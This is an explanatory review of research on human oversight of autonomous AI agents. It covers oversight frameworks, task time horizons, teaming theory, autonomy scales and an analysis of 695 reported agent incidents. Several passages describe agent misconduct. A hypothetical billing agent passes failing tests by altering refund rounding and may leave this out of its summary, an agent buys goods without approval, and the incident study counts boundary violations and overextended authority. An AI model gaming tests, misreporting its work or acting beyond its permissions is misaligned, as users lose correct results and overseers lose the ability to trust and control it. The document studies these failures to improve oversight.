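# Human oversight of autonomous AI agents: what research on human-AI teams offers

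## AI agents, human oversight and the study of human-AI teams

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal set by a person and takes many actions on its own, such as running commands, editing files or making purchases. When a chatbot answers one question, its user has one answer to judge. An agent told to fix a fault in a program may read the code, guess at the cause, change several files, run the tests and start over, and the person who set the goal may see none of this until it finishes. Companies and regulators still expect someone to supervise the agent. Engineers and psychologists have spent decades studying how well people supervise autopilots, power plants and remote vehicles, and research on human-AI teams grew partly out of that work.

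Autonomy, in what follows, means how much an agent does between one point of human involvement and the next. An agent that asks before every command has little of it. The same agent has a great deal when its user lets it work through the night, so autonomy depends on the arrangement at least as much as on the model. The committee behind the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force, took a similar view and broke the matter into two questions: autonomy from whom, and autonomy to do what? A person who may act only on an order has low autonomy for that action, however capable the person is. A piece of space hardware that drops into "safe mode" when it detects trouble has high autonomy over that one protective function, and it needs no AI for it. (Researchers have also built graded scales of autonomy, which a later section takes up.)

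A human-AI team is one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other to complete a task. This mutual dependence distinguishes a team from a person with equipment. As the committee pointed out, a soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but these are not team members. Several people who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. Researchers dispute whether an AI system should ever be called a "teammate", but the definition doesn't depend on that word.

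### What oversight should achieve

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but laws and policies of this kind seldom specify what the overseer should do. In the summer of 2025, computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre, to work this out. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), offers a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it.

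Under this definition, oversight must be deliberate, so a user who happens to notice something odd doesn't count. An organisation has to give somebody the role, train them and put them where they can act. Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that measure, a reviewer who accepts every output achieves nothing, even if oversight is their formal role. Overseers can intervene by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a decision to someone else, or having the system retrained or redesigned.

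Oversight can reduce harm in three ways, each more demanding than the last. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. The person needs enough awareness of the situation to take over safely, which is hard for someone who was doing something else a moment ago. The second, error detection, is harder because the system keeps running as normal despite the error. The overseer has to recognise that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. Success depends on whether the error can be detected at all, whether this particular overseer is able to spot it, and whether the available interventions would fix it.

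The most demanding aim is synergy, in which person and system together outperform either alone. It requires the overseer to intervene when outputs are bad and leave good ones unchanged. Suppose an AI system gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, and a reviewer corrects 6 of them but also overrides 8 right answers. Together they make 12 errors (4 missed and 8 added), 2 more than the system would have made without the reviewer. This is why Gaube and colleagues count the risks that human intervention introduces alongside the risks of the AI system itself.

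Their running example is a hospital tool that examines CT scans of the head for acute bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability that there is a haemorrhage; radiologists or emergency doctors look at the images and make the decision. The tool may miss a bleed, delay a diagnosis or prompt treatment that nobody needed. Oversight of it happens in at least three layers, which differ mainly in what the overseer looks at and how soon the intervention bites:

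- In real-time oversight, a person watches individual outputs and can change or stop them before they do harm. A radiologist sees that the tool has flagged a bleed that isn't there, overrides it and corrects the report for that patient.
- Systemic oversight works on patterns across many cases. A clinical safety officer follows the tool's false alarms and misses over days or weeks, looking for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. A governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, or developers may retrain it.
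- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer in the hospital might use patient reports to order that the developers retrain the model.

The layers are roles, and one person can hold several. The radiologist who corrects a report is both using the tool and overseeing it. If the radiologist also reports the odd pattern to the safety officer, the problem moves from the real-time layer to the systemic one. In every layer, the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes, then monitors what the intervention changed and repeats the cycle.

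In this scheme, monitoring can fail because the overseer lacks the relevant information, doesn't notice it, or misreads it. Intervention also requires that the overseer have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that a helpful action be available in time. The head scan is a fairly easy case on all these counts. There is one image and one output, and the radiologist can examine the same image the tool analysed and form an independent opinion. An agent's work rarely consists of a single input and output that an overseer can check this way.

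### Why nobody can follow every step

The best available measure of how long that work has become is the time horizon, a statistic from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people as they attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually half the time. The length is the time a human expert takes, not the agent's running time.

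In March 2025 the longest horizon, measured in a skilled person's working time, was about an hour. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold per year.

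The trend is more certain than the exact figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For the 27-hour horizon, that gives a range of about 12 to 62 hours. The difference hardly matters for oversight, because nobody is going to read along with even 12 hours of expert work.

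At a model's 50% horizon, the agent fails half the time, so the longest tasks that people can plausibly hand over are as likely to fail as to succeed. An overseer who skips checking these tasks because there is too much to check misses the checks that would be most useful.

In a hypothetical session, a developer asks an agent to move an online shop's billing code to a new payment provider, then turns to other work. Over the next ninety minutes the agent takes 600 actions, or one every nine seconds. It opens or searches files 280 times, makes 170 edits, runs 140 tests and other commands, and stops at ten approval steps, where it must wait for a person to accept or refuse what it proposes. Reviewing every action for thirty seconds would take the developer five hours, more than three times as long as the work itself, and thirty seconds is not long to understand an edit to billing code. Around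 action 400 a test fails, and the agent gets it to pass by changing how refunds round to the nearest cent. Every test passes from then on, and none of the ten approval requests concerns that edit. The developer reads the agent's closing summary, looks over the larger changes and accepts all of the agent's work.

Under the scheme that Gaube and colleagues propose, this was a failure of detection. The information was available in the log, but the developer did not notice the edit. If the developer had seen the line, interpretation might have failed next, because judging it takes some knowledge of how the shop keeps its accounts. The developer had full authority to stop the agent throughout, but this made no difference. Handover did not help either, because the agent never got stuck or asked anyone to take over.

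Automatic checks fill part of the gap, but agents have advanced furthest on the tasks that a machine can check. METR's update also included tasks that require judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, gives two of the results. When asked to design new evaluations of AI systems, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On work like this, agents are weaker and overseers have no test suite to rely on, so human attention is most valuable there, if overseers have any to spare.

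Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight, the main focus of their framework, may be infeasible for systems in which several models or agents interact. Such systems might also need containment, with guardrails in place before deployment. The billing example suggests that a single agent with enough autonomy raises much the same difficulty. They also warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. A developer who approves ten requests out of 600 actions is at least close to that position.

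### Where the research comes from

People had to supervise machines they could not follow step by step long before AI agents existed. In 1934 Fritz Roethlisberger and William Dickson used the phrase "supervisory control" for the division of functions among workers in a production team. It got its present meaning in the 1970s, largely through the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who worked with William Verplank on undersea vehicles and manipulators that an operator directs from a distance. Steering every movement of a remote machine is slow, particularly when signals arrive late, so the operator sets a goal, a computer handles the details, and the operator watches. In Sheridan's account with Gunnar Johannsen, which the National Academies quote, the supervisor checks whether operations are "normal and proceeding as desired", diagnoses difficulties and intervenes when something goes wrong. A developer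 using a coding agent is in nearly the same position, but supervises a program instead of a remote machine.

Most of the early evidence came from aviation and process control (the running of power stations, refineries and chemical plants). Pilots and plant operators were spending more and more of their time watching automation that usually worked, and accidents led researchers to study how this affected them. In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified a central difficulty: automation takes away the routine practice that keeps operators skilled, but leaves them to deal with the situations it cannot handle. Gaube and colleagues cite her in describing the same dilemma for AI, where using the technology may erode the expertise needed to oversee it.

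A separate line of work dealt with teams of people. Researchers began studying military units in the 1950s, and others studied submarine crews and Antarctic expeditions, to learn what made groups perform well under pressure. The factors they identified included clear communication, members who took on extra tasks when needed, and shared mental models, meaning compatible ideas of the situation and of what each member would do next. By the mid-1990s some researchers were applying these ideas to AI systems acting as team members. The term "human-autonomy team" came to mean people and autonomous agents that work as a coordinated unit. NASA researchers proposed three requirements for such teams: two-way communication about goals and reasons, visibility of what the automation is doing and why, and a human operator who directs how the work is divided.

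Many experiments followed, but they have not produced a unified theory. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers, published between 2007 and 2024, in which real people worked with relatively autonomous agents toward a shared goal. They selected these from about 6,000 papers in journals and conferences on human-computer interaction. They describe the field as fragmented and say that many of its research questions rest on researchers' intuition. Most of the studies concern how people and agents divide roles and coordinate. Far fewer look at how a team forms or how it changes over long use. The shortage of studies on long use is unfortunate, because some people work with an agent every day for a year.

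The 2022 report already mentioned is the most ambitious attempt to set an agenda for the field. The Air Force Research Laboratory wanted to know how people and AI systems could work together in operations that span several domains, such as air, space and cyberspace. The study focused on human effectiveness and left out the software side of AI, human-robot interaction and the pairing of crewed with uncrewed aircraft. Its chapters cover topics including team processes, situation awareness, trust, bias and training. The committee set out 57 research objectives and sorted them into near-, mid- and far-term work.

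Several of these objectives concern measurement. The committee wanted metrics for how well an AI system manages its dependencies on other team members, and models that predict a team's performance in failures as well as in routine work. It also proposed an "over-promise rate", which the National Academies define as the share of relevant situations in which a system falls short of what people expect of it. The rate falls when the system becomes more capable or when people expect less of it. Another proposed measure is the ratio of the time an AI system needs to resolve its uncertainty about a situation to the time available for the decision. This ratio should stay far below one, because even an accurate, well-explained assessment is of little use to a team if it comes too late.

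The committee also judged, contrary to a common assumption, that a person working with an AI system will outperform either alone only if people can understand and predict what the system does, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time. The committee wrote this in 2022, before agents could work for hours on an open-ended software task. Each condition is harder to meet when the system has taken 600 actions and its overseer has looked at a few dozen.

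## Whether an AI agent is a team member or a supervised tool

The developer in the billing example and the agent that rewrote the code depend on each other, which is enough for the minimal definition of a human-AI team. Most researchers require more. McNeese's slide presentation *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* lists the conditions from a review of 76 studies by Thomas O'Neill, McNeese and others: two or more members work interdependently toward a common goal, at least one of them is an autonomous agent, and that agent has its own role and a significant degree of agency. In the review, agency begins when a system proposes an action and carries it out once a person approves, which is a fairly low bar.

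A coding agent meets most of these conditions. It needs a goal, access to the code and answers that only the developer can give, and the developer needs the code it writes. It does work that another programmer would otherwise do, and it selects its own files and commands. But it may not meet the condition of a common goal. The agent that changed how refunds round was working toward passing tests, while the developer wanted correct refunds. They shared a goal if that means working toward the same stated result, but probably not if it means caring about the same outcome.

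Stricter definitions of teaming exclude most agents. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) reserve the term for the most interdependent kind of collaboration, and only when it includes social bonding. Few developers form that kind of bond with a coding agent. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of the field, reports that people tend to view AI as a subordinate rather than a true teammate.

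### What joint work requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) is the most influential account of what a machine would have to do to be a "team player". It defines joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who coordinate with each other. Joint activity requires the participants to enter into a "Basic Compact", which is a mostly unspoken agreement to work together. They must also be able to predict and direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

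Under the compact, each participant must sometimes set aside a short-term goal for the joint one, repair misunderstandings when they come to light, and signal before dropping out. Participants must also work continuously to maintain common ground. During an army exercise that Klein and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one staff member had noticed it, so he phoned to make sure.

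The ten challenges apply these requirements to machines. An agent should be able to enter a compact, model what the other participants intend, act predictably, accept direction, reveal its status and intentions, interpret other people's signals, negotiate goals, plan collaboratively, help manage attention, and limit the effort coordination takes. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) condenses most of this into three properties that an engineer can build for: observability, predictability and directability. Each works in both directions between agent and person.

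Observability means that each participant shows the others the relevant parts of its status and what it knows about the team, the task and the environment. Participants must also be able to notice and interpret such signals. A coding agent is observable if the developer can see that it has failed the refund test three times and is now editing the rounding rule. The same fact is hard to see if it is only recorded in a log of 600 actions. The agent should also detect that the developer has meanwhile changed the same file.

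Predictability means that others can reasonably rely on a participant's actions when they plan their own. If an agent has always run the tests before saving its changes and has never touched the live database, a developer can plan to leave it working over lunch. Klein and colleagues noted the irony that making an agent more adaptable may also make it less predictable, and people may then hesitate to adapt to it.

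Directability is the ability to direct the behaviour of others and to be directed by them. The developer can tell the agent halfway through a task to leave refunds alone, and the agent can influence the developer by warning that the new payment provider handles refunds differently. Klein and colleagues emphasise policies, which are rules that let people limit what an agent may do without rewriting its code. A rule that blocks edits to the accounting folder keeps working while the developer is away, whereas a stop button needs someone there to press it.

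Johnson and colleagues aim for sufficient observability, predictability and directability for the work at hand, rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Six hundred notifications, for example, would be about as unhelpful to the billing developer as the log was.

### The argument for the team view

The first of the argument's three steps is that people and agents depend on each other. Johnson and colleagues define interdependence as the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning that the work cannot proceed until they are met. For example, the agent cannot log in to the payment provider until the developer supplies a password. Others are "soft", meaning that they offer a chance to do better, as when the agent mentions in passing that an old function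 looks broken. Johnson and colleagues suspect that handling soft dependencies well is often what separates great teams from good ones.

Their example of a guide dog shows why delegation doesn't remove the need for control. A blind person depends on the dog for navigation, but once the dog is leading, a new dependency appears because the person has to control where it goes. Similarly, a developer who hands coding to an agent no longer needs to write the code, but now needs some way to steer and check the work.

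Coordination breaks down when the parties don't know enough about each other. The evidence for this comes mainly from aviation. Klein and colleagues describe automation that compensates for uneven lift when ice forms on a wing but doesn't show the crew that it is doing so. The pilots may learn of the problem only when the automation nears its limit, and then take over late and unprepared. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) went further in *How to make automated systems team players*, arguing that many such systems perform adequately only because people make up for machines that don't communicate well. This evidence consists of observations and accident histories, so it shows how coordination fails better than it shows how often.

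The conclusion is that designers should apply what researchers know about human teams. This third step is the weakest, because a requirement that holds among people may have no equivalent in a machine. Klein and colleagues recognized part of this problem. People often guess what a teammate is thinking by asking what they would think in the same position, and this works poorly with machines. It may work even worse with an agent that writes fluent English, because the fluency encourages people to guess this way.

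### Objections and replies

In 2007 the communication researchers Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned whether robots could succeed as teammates. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so they may prove untrustworthy and people will reject them from their teams. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a machine cannot answer for what it does, so responsibility has to stay with people, and calling the machine a teammate obscures this. He also argues that using the word encourages users to expect human judgment and designers to imitate people when they should be building better controls. Groom and Nass expected people to trust machine teammates too little, while Shneiderman worries that people will trust them too much.

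Defenders of the team view can reply to Groom and Nass that a team member need not be an equal. Klein and colleagues conceded in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the kind of compact people make. They thought agents might one day join a team as a young child or a novice can, interpreting things literally and with little feel for nuance. Some of that gap has closed. Few agents in 2004 could read an operator's signals with any understanding, whereas a current coding agent takes instructions in ordinary language and can ask what the developer meant. It is still as unclear as it was then whether an agent is committed to anything.

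A second possible reply is that interdependence requires no sense of self. This is true on Johnson and colleagues' definition, but that definition also covers a train's engine and cargo car. They use this example themselves, with the engine supplying the power and the cargo car supplying the space. Interdependence alone therefore can't make anything a teammate in the sense that Groom and Nass had in mind.

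Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, reviewed research on human teams and drew from it the social elements they consider central to teams with autonomous systems. This won't persuade sceptics, who doubt that findings about human teams apply to teams that include machines.

Someone who considers an agent a team member can point out that human teams also have members who don't answer for the final result, because a leader does. That argument works only if someone actually holds the leader's role, and it doesn't refute Shneiderman's main point that a person has to answer for the agent's work, whatever the agent is called.

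### Experiments on labels, shared stakes and autonomy

Researchers can test whether the word "teammate" invites undue trust, and Nass had done so a decade before his article with Groom. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank 12 items by their importance for survival in a desert, discuss each item with a computer, and rank them again. The experimenters told some students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and others that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and the rest that only their own work would count.

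The team name had no detectable effect on any measure, though with about 14 students in each condition, the study could have missed a modest one. The shared evaluation affected every measure. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, rated the computer's information more highly and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. Yet the computer's advice was the same in every condition, and its rankings contained no expertise. A formula produced them by shifting the items in each student's own ranking, so an item the student put second, for example, came out fifth.

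This partly favors the team view, since calling the agent a teammate looks fairly harmless. The effect of the shared evaluation is more worrying for oversight. A developer whose manager judges the finished code already shares an evaluation with the agent, whether or not anyone calls it a teammate. That same developer is supposed to resist the agent's bad suggestions.

In *Social Interactions with Autonomous Agents*, Walliser (2017) ran two experiments that separated the effect of seeing a partner as a teammate from the effect of team-building. In the first, people who regarded their partner as a teammate felt and behaved better toward it than people who regarded it as a tool, but they didn't perform significantly better. In the second, participants set goals and clarified roles with their partner before starting, and performance improved along with feelings and behaviour. Participants also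 communicated differently with human and autonomous partners. Simply believing that a partner is autonomous may account for some of this difference. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* reports on 46 all-human teams. In two conditions, the researchers led participants to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. In interviews afterwards, the teams differed in how they described the teamwork.

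Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, varied the agents' level of autonomy, not whether they were described as teammates or tools. All participants worked with four simulated drones at four levels of autonomy. In each five-minute mission, the drones searched a desert town for soldiers. The participant had to make sure each soldier was correctly marked as friendly, neutral or enemy, then choose a safe route for a convoy. The drones missed two soldiers per mission. They also mislabelled two more, except in the manual setting, where they offered no labels. The researchers analysed data from 41 people, each of whom flew all four missions in varying order.

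| Setting | What the drones did after finding a target | Targets correctly identified | Workload score | Wrong routes (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Photographed it | 84.3% | 61.2 | 4 |
| Advice | Also suggested a label | 85.0% | 60.8 | 0 |
| Consent | Filled in a label for the person to confirm or change | 89.1% | 54.0 | 1 |
| Veto | Labelled it and closed the case; the person could still change it | 88.5% | 52.6 | 2 |

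Accuracy was higher, and workload and stress were lower, under consent and veto than under the other two settings. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of the three measures, but participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected under veto, where they had the least to do. By the researchers' count, the drones found 24 of 26 targets and labelled 22 correctly, or about 85%. The score under veto was 88.5%, or about 23 of 26, so the person supervising the drones corrected, on balance, about one of their four errors.

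More autonomy did not make the drones feel more like teammates. Trust ratings didn't differ significantly across the settings, and coordination ratings stayed between 3.21 and 3.38 on a four-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of participants skipped the coordination question, and Rebensky and colleagues suggest they may have felt that no coordination was taking place. The trust result deserves some caution because the researchers removed six people whose trust scores or numbers of manual photographs, which the researchers used to measure distrust, were far from the average. Removing them narrowed the spread on the measures meant to reveal a difference.

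### What users mean by "human control"

Outside the laboratory, users differ in what they want to control. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two Reddit communities that became active on 30 January 2026, using 865 posts and 1,868 comments collected up to 6 February. One community discusses OpenClaw, software for running agents on one's own machine. The other discusses Moltbook, a social platform where AI agents post and people mostly watch.

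In their reading, both groups talk about human control but mean different things by it. OpenClaw users want limits on action, covering who may run what, with which permissions, and how to undo the damage. Moltbook forum users are concerned with legitimacy, including whether a post really comes from an agent, who is responsible for it, and how seriously to take it. The first group treats an agent much like a powerful tool, while the second treats it as a social actor whose standing is uncertain.

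The statistical evidence for this is weak. A program sorted the threads into three topics by the words in them, and one analyst assigned a theme to each topic. "Human control" accounted for 55% of the OpenClaw discussion and 20% of the Moltbook discussion. The published lists of top words include the names of the two products but not "control", "approve" or "permission", so some of the difference may reflect people naming the product they use. The distinction is still useful because a permission system won't settle who answers for an agent's public statements, and a "written by AI" label won't stop an agent from deleting a folder.

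### Design advice that holds on either view

The case for observability, predictability and directability holds whether the agent is a teammate or a tool. Someone who supervises a tool also needs to see what it is doing, anticipate what it will do next and change its course. The team view adds a reason to build in these properties from the start, but a designer who agrees with Shneiderman would want them just as much.

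The same goes for agreeing on goals and roles before work begins. Walliser found that doing this with the partner helped, and a developer who sees it as configuring a tool would specify much the same things: which results count as success, which files are off limits, and which questions to refer to a person. An instruction not to change refund amounts would have set a limit for the billing agent that the tests did not.

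The two views could differ on goal negotiation, since a full team member might revise the goal. A workable compromise is to let the agent propose a change and explain why, but allow only a named person to adopt it. This keeps a person accountable, as Shneiderman wants, and still lets the agent report that the original plan no longer makes sense.

Agents should also signal that they are having difficulty before they fail. Klein and colleagues warned that fixed alarm thresholds tend to go off too early or too late, so an agent either interrupts constantly or stays silent until the trouble is serious. For a coding agent, a better trigger might combine several signs, such as repeated failures on one test followed by an edit to code that handles money. Their tenth challenge is a reason to limit these signals, because each one takes somebody's time. A developer who gets forty such warnings an hour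 will stop reading them, whether they come from a teammate or a tool.

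## Degrees of autonomy and how failures change with them

Whether a company calls its agent a teammate or a tool, someone has to decide how much it may do before a person steps in again. Engineers have put that amount on a scale since the 1970s. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten ways to divide the work between the operator of a remote undersea vehicle and a computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the ten levels in the form that most researchers now use, which runs roughly as follows:

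| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to |
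| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The biggest change for oversight comes between levels 5 and 6, because an operator who does nothing blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. From level 7 upward the computer acts first, and the levels differ mainly in what the operator learns afterwards. In the drone experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, the advice setting was about level 4, consent level 5 and veto level 6.

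The ten levels mostly describe who decides and who acts. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore split a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let designers automate each to a different level. The hospital tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, for example, does a lot of analysis but carries out no actions. Researchers call the total amount of automation across the four stages the "degree of automation". It rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more within one. People tend to take over less well from a failed system when the degree of automation is high.

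*An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI* (Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues, 2022) explains how a designer would use the model. The designer picks a level of automation for one stage, then asks whether it would overload operators, make them complacent, reduce their awareness or erode their skills. If the level passes, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, then repeats the process for the other stages. Even full automation of decisions may be acceptable if nobody has to step in when the system fails, or if operators would have time to respond.

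Niehaus and colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 employees in Germany by telephone and concluded that much workplace automation there occurs at the decision stage, where software tells workers what to do next and the workers do it. Workplaces therefore don't necessarily automate the early stages first.

### Ranking agents by the user's role

With a coding agent it is hard to list in advance the decisions that a designer would grade, because the agent picks its own steps. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade the user's involvement instead. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, and distinguish five roles. Their running example is a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

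- An operator (level 1) plans the whole job and calls on the agent for help, such as search terms or a summary.
- A collaborator (level 2) shares the planning and the work, can edit whatever the agent produces, and can take over at any moment.
- A consultant (level 3) gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. The user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no direct way to take over.
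- An approver (level 4) hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a consequential action signed off. The agent chooses the datasets itself and asks the user to confirm the report's format.
- An observer (level 5) can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch, and nothing else.

Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy and that the model's capabilities don't determine it. The test they propose doesn't fully fit this claim. They would run an agent alone on a set of tasks, add human help round by round until it reached a target score, and then assign a level based on how much help it needed. A more capable agent would need less help and so get a higher level, even if its developers had designed it to ask for human input just as often.

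The five roles are already used in risk management. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts them and requires stricter governance at the higher levels. But "level 3" means little unless the scale is specified. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, these roles describe the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

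### One coding agent on three scales

In the hypothetical billing session, an agent took 600 actions and stopped for approval ten times. Its work spans several of Sheridan and Verplank's levels. The approval requests are at level 5. The larger changes, which the agent made and then reported in its closing summary, are at level 7. The edit to how refunds round was visible only to someone who opened the log, so it is at level 8, or level 9 if the agent chose to leave it out of the summary. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) allows for this spread by matching each of its own five levels to a range on the older scale.

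In terms of the four-stage model, the agent handled the first three stages (gathering information, analysing it and choosing what to do) with almost no human input. In the fourth stage, it carried out most of its choices unaided but had to submit some for approval. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the developer counts as an approver for the whole session, even though the agent took hundreds of actions that nobody approved.

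The scales diverge more sharply if the developer removes the agent's power to change anything, so that it can only read the code overnight and recommend a fix in the morning. The agent drops to level 4 of the ten. In the four-stage model, the action stage becomes manual, while gathering and analysis stay as automated as before. But by Feng and colleagues' definition, the agent's autonomy need not fall, because it still works all night without its user. They would say it has lost "agency", the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on its tools. Their example of low agency and high autonomy is an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. For an overseer, the read-only agent is plainly safer, but the user's role alone would not show that.

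### What a level leaves out

The human-factors researcher David Kaber has collected several complaints about such scales. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, these include complaints that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and don't address the right design question. A designer needs to know which function the machine performs, under what conditions, and whether anyone can undo the result. For example, an agent that deletes a file and then reports the deletion is at level 7 whether or not a backup exists.

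Experiments support the point that the effects of automation depend on which functions are automated. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, people worked on a dynamic control task with different parts of it automated. Performance was worse when person and system drew up the options together than when either did so alone. A ladder that places shared work halfway between manual and automatic gives no reason to expect that result. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what comes next), but raised performance only slightly.

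Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to Kaber, agree that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems that designers of real systems face. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the role-based scales leave out the mental demands of each role. The approver's role is more demanding than its name suggests, because doing it well means judging each request as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and earlier actions.

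Much of this criticism arguably applies only to scales that give a whole system a single number. Parasuraman and colleagues already grade each function separately and consider the consequences of errors. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", with which an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover one set of tools in one environment, and the developer would have to renew it if either changed. These approaches handle function and conditions well, but none of the three scales considers whether an action can be reversed, and reports of real failures suggest that they should.

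### What 695 reported incidents have in common

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied how failures between people and agents vary with the agents' autonomy. They started from 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They searched for known agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot", and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then read the linked reports and kept 695 incidents, dropping cases that involved no real agent, no actual harm, or no breakdown between an agent and the people using or encountering it.

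Wang and colleagues coded autonomy as low if a person took part in each contribution the agent made, and as high if the agent led and people only delegated, approved or watched. They coded 453 incidents (65%) as low autonomy and 242 (35%) as high. They based this on the role people actually had when the failure happened, which can differ from the role the designer intended. For example, Feng and colleagues class OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, as a collaborator-level product. But when a journalist asked it to find cheap eggs nearby, it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card, which Wang and colleagues count as a high-autonomy failure.

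The researchers derived their categories from the incidents themselves, starting with 200 chosen at random and revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. They ended up with 12 failure modes in three stages, and one incident can involve several modes.

| Failure mode | What goes wrong | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **During the interaction** | | | |
| Unclear agent role | People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 63 | 25 |
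| Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 | 40 |
| Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 | 19 |
| Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 45 | 36 |
| Boundary violation | It does more, or reaches further, than the user asked | 170 | 91 |
| **When something is wrong** | | | |
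| Failure goes undetected | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| No timely intervention | The failure is visible, but too late to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tries to stop it or take over, and this doesn't work | 25 | 17 |
| No effective repair | Nobody can undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 |
| **Over time** | | | |
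| Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 | 13 |
| Overextended authority | Permission for one purpose spreads to others | 16 | 28 |
| Unhealthy dependency | People lean on the agent for support, judgment or tasks they once handled | 49 | 5 |

All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Two coders independently classified a fifth of the incidents. They agreed almost perfectly on autonomy (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.95) and well on the failure modes (0.74 to 0.93), so the classification is fairly reliable.

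The counts cover only what the press and the two collections reported. They don't measure how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many sessions went well or how many failures were never made public. The search also missed some cases. Wang and colleagues checked 280 records that it had left out and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests about 230 are missing overall, although all 23 fitted the existing modes. The 38 undetected failures at high autonomy are probably the most misleading figure in the table, because someone has to discover an error before anyone can report it. The refund edit in the billing session, for example, might never have been discovered.

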